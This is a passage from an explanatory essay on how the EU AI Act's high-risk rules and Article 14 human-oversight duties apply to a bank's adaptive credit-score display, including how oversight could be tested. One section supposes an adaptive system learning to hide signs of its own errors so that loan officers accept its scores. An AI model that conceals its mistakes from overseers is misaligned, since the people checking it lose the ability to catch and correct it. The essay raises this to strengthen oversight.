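This system is almost certainly high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the Act's list includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. A listed system is exempt only if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The bank chose these thresholds to change decisions, which weakens any argument that the display only changes the format of a score. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, according to the amended text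 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and scoring applicants involves profiling. Under draft guidelines described in William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk, so calling the display a separate function would not help the bank.

The bank may also have duties towards its officers, because the high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. To choose the thresholds, the bank has to analyse how each officer decides.

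Article 5 probably does not ban the display if the bank explains it to officers, states the thresholds truthfully, and has evidence that it improves decisions. The answer would be different for altered explanations that led officers to refuse more women. These would deceive the officers and harm the applicants, but Article 5 covers harm to people other than those deceived, and financial harm includes exclusion.

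From December 2027, the bank's system will also have to meet human oversight requirements. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override it.

A threshold makes it harder for officers with their own information to override the AI, because they may need the exact score. The bank could let officers see the exact score on request. But many loan specialists preferred the exact score when offered a choice, so officers might ask for it often and lose the benefit of the threshold. Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, but the specialists in the loan experiment would have done better by following the AI more.

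In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that under data protection law, producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. Applicants have extra rights over such decisions. The more an adaptive display leads loan officers to follow the score, the harder it is for the bank to argue that a person made the decision.

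### Can people oversee a system that chooses what they see?

Article 14 relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes, but an adaptive system also shapes what that person notices. A system that learns which display makes an officer accept its score may learn to hide the signs that would have made the officer doubt the score. An officer who has completed the training, knows about automation bias and has a working stop button could still approve the system's mistakes. The experiments on disclosure also suggest that knowing about an influence does little to protect people from it.

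The Act's division of responsibility may make this worse. Providers, who develop the system, must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For instance, a software company can supply a warning, but the bank using the software decides how many applications each officer must review in an hour.

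*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and can stop the system. This takes little effort, but the bank in the example could pass even if its officers accept most of the AI's errors. Alternatively, researchers could test the person and the system together by measuring whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. They could also compare several displays. Such a test would address much of the objection, because a display that hides mistakes would lead to worse decisions.

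For the bank, a test could use old applications with known outcomes. Half the officers would see their personal thresholds and half would see an ordinary score. Suppose officers accept 60% of wrong recommendations with the ordinary score. The test would need about 356 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If the AI is wrong on 18% of applications, as in the loan experiment, that means about 2,000 applications per group, or 40 officers reviewing 50 each. The test would need to be somewhat larger because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike.

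A large bank could afford this, but the test would show only whether personal thresholds work on average. Each officer would see about nine wrong recommendations, so each officer's result would have a margin of error of roughly 32 percentage points either way. Regulators would therefore have to approve the method for choosing thresholds, then require the bank to repeat the test as the system and its officers change. Langer and colleagues warn that repeated testing is expensive and needs expertise that small companies often lack. They suggest starting with checklists and adding experiments where the results are unclear. A checklist is unlikely to be enough for adaptive displays, because it can't show how a display affects the person reading it.

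Article 14 does not explicitly require such experiments. When Langer and colleagues wrote, standards bodies were still working out how companies should demonstrate effective oversight. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

Joint testing also requires a way to tell good decisions from bad ones, and there is none for someone deciding whether to save for a home or retire early. Ordinary budgeting and investment advice is not on the Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 would not protect a person using a savings app to make that choice, even after 2027.
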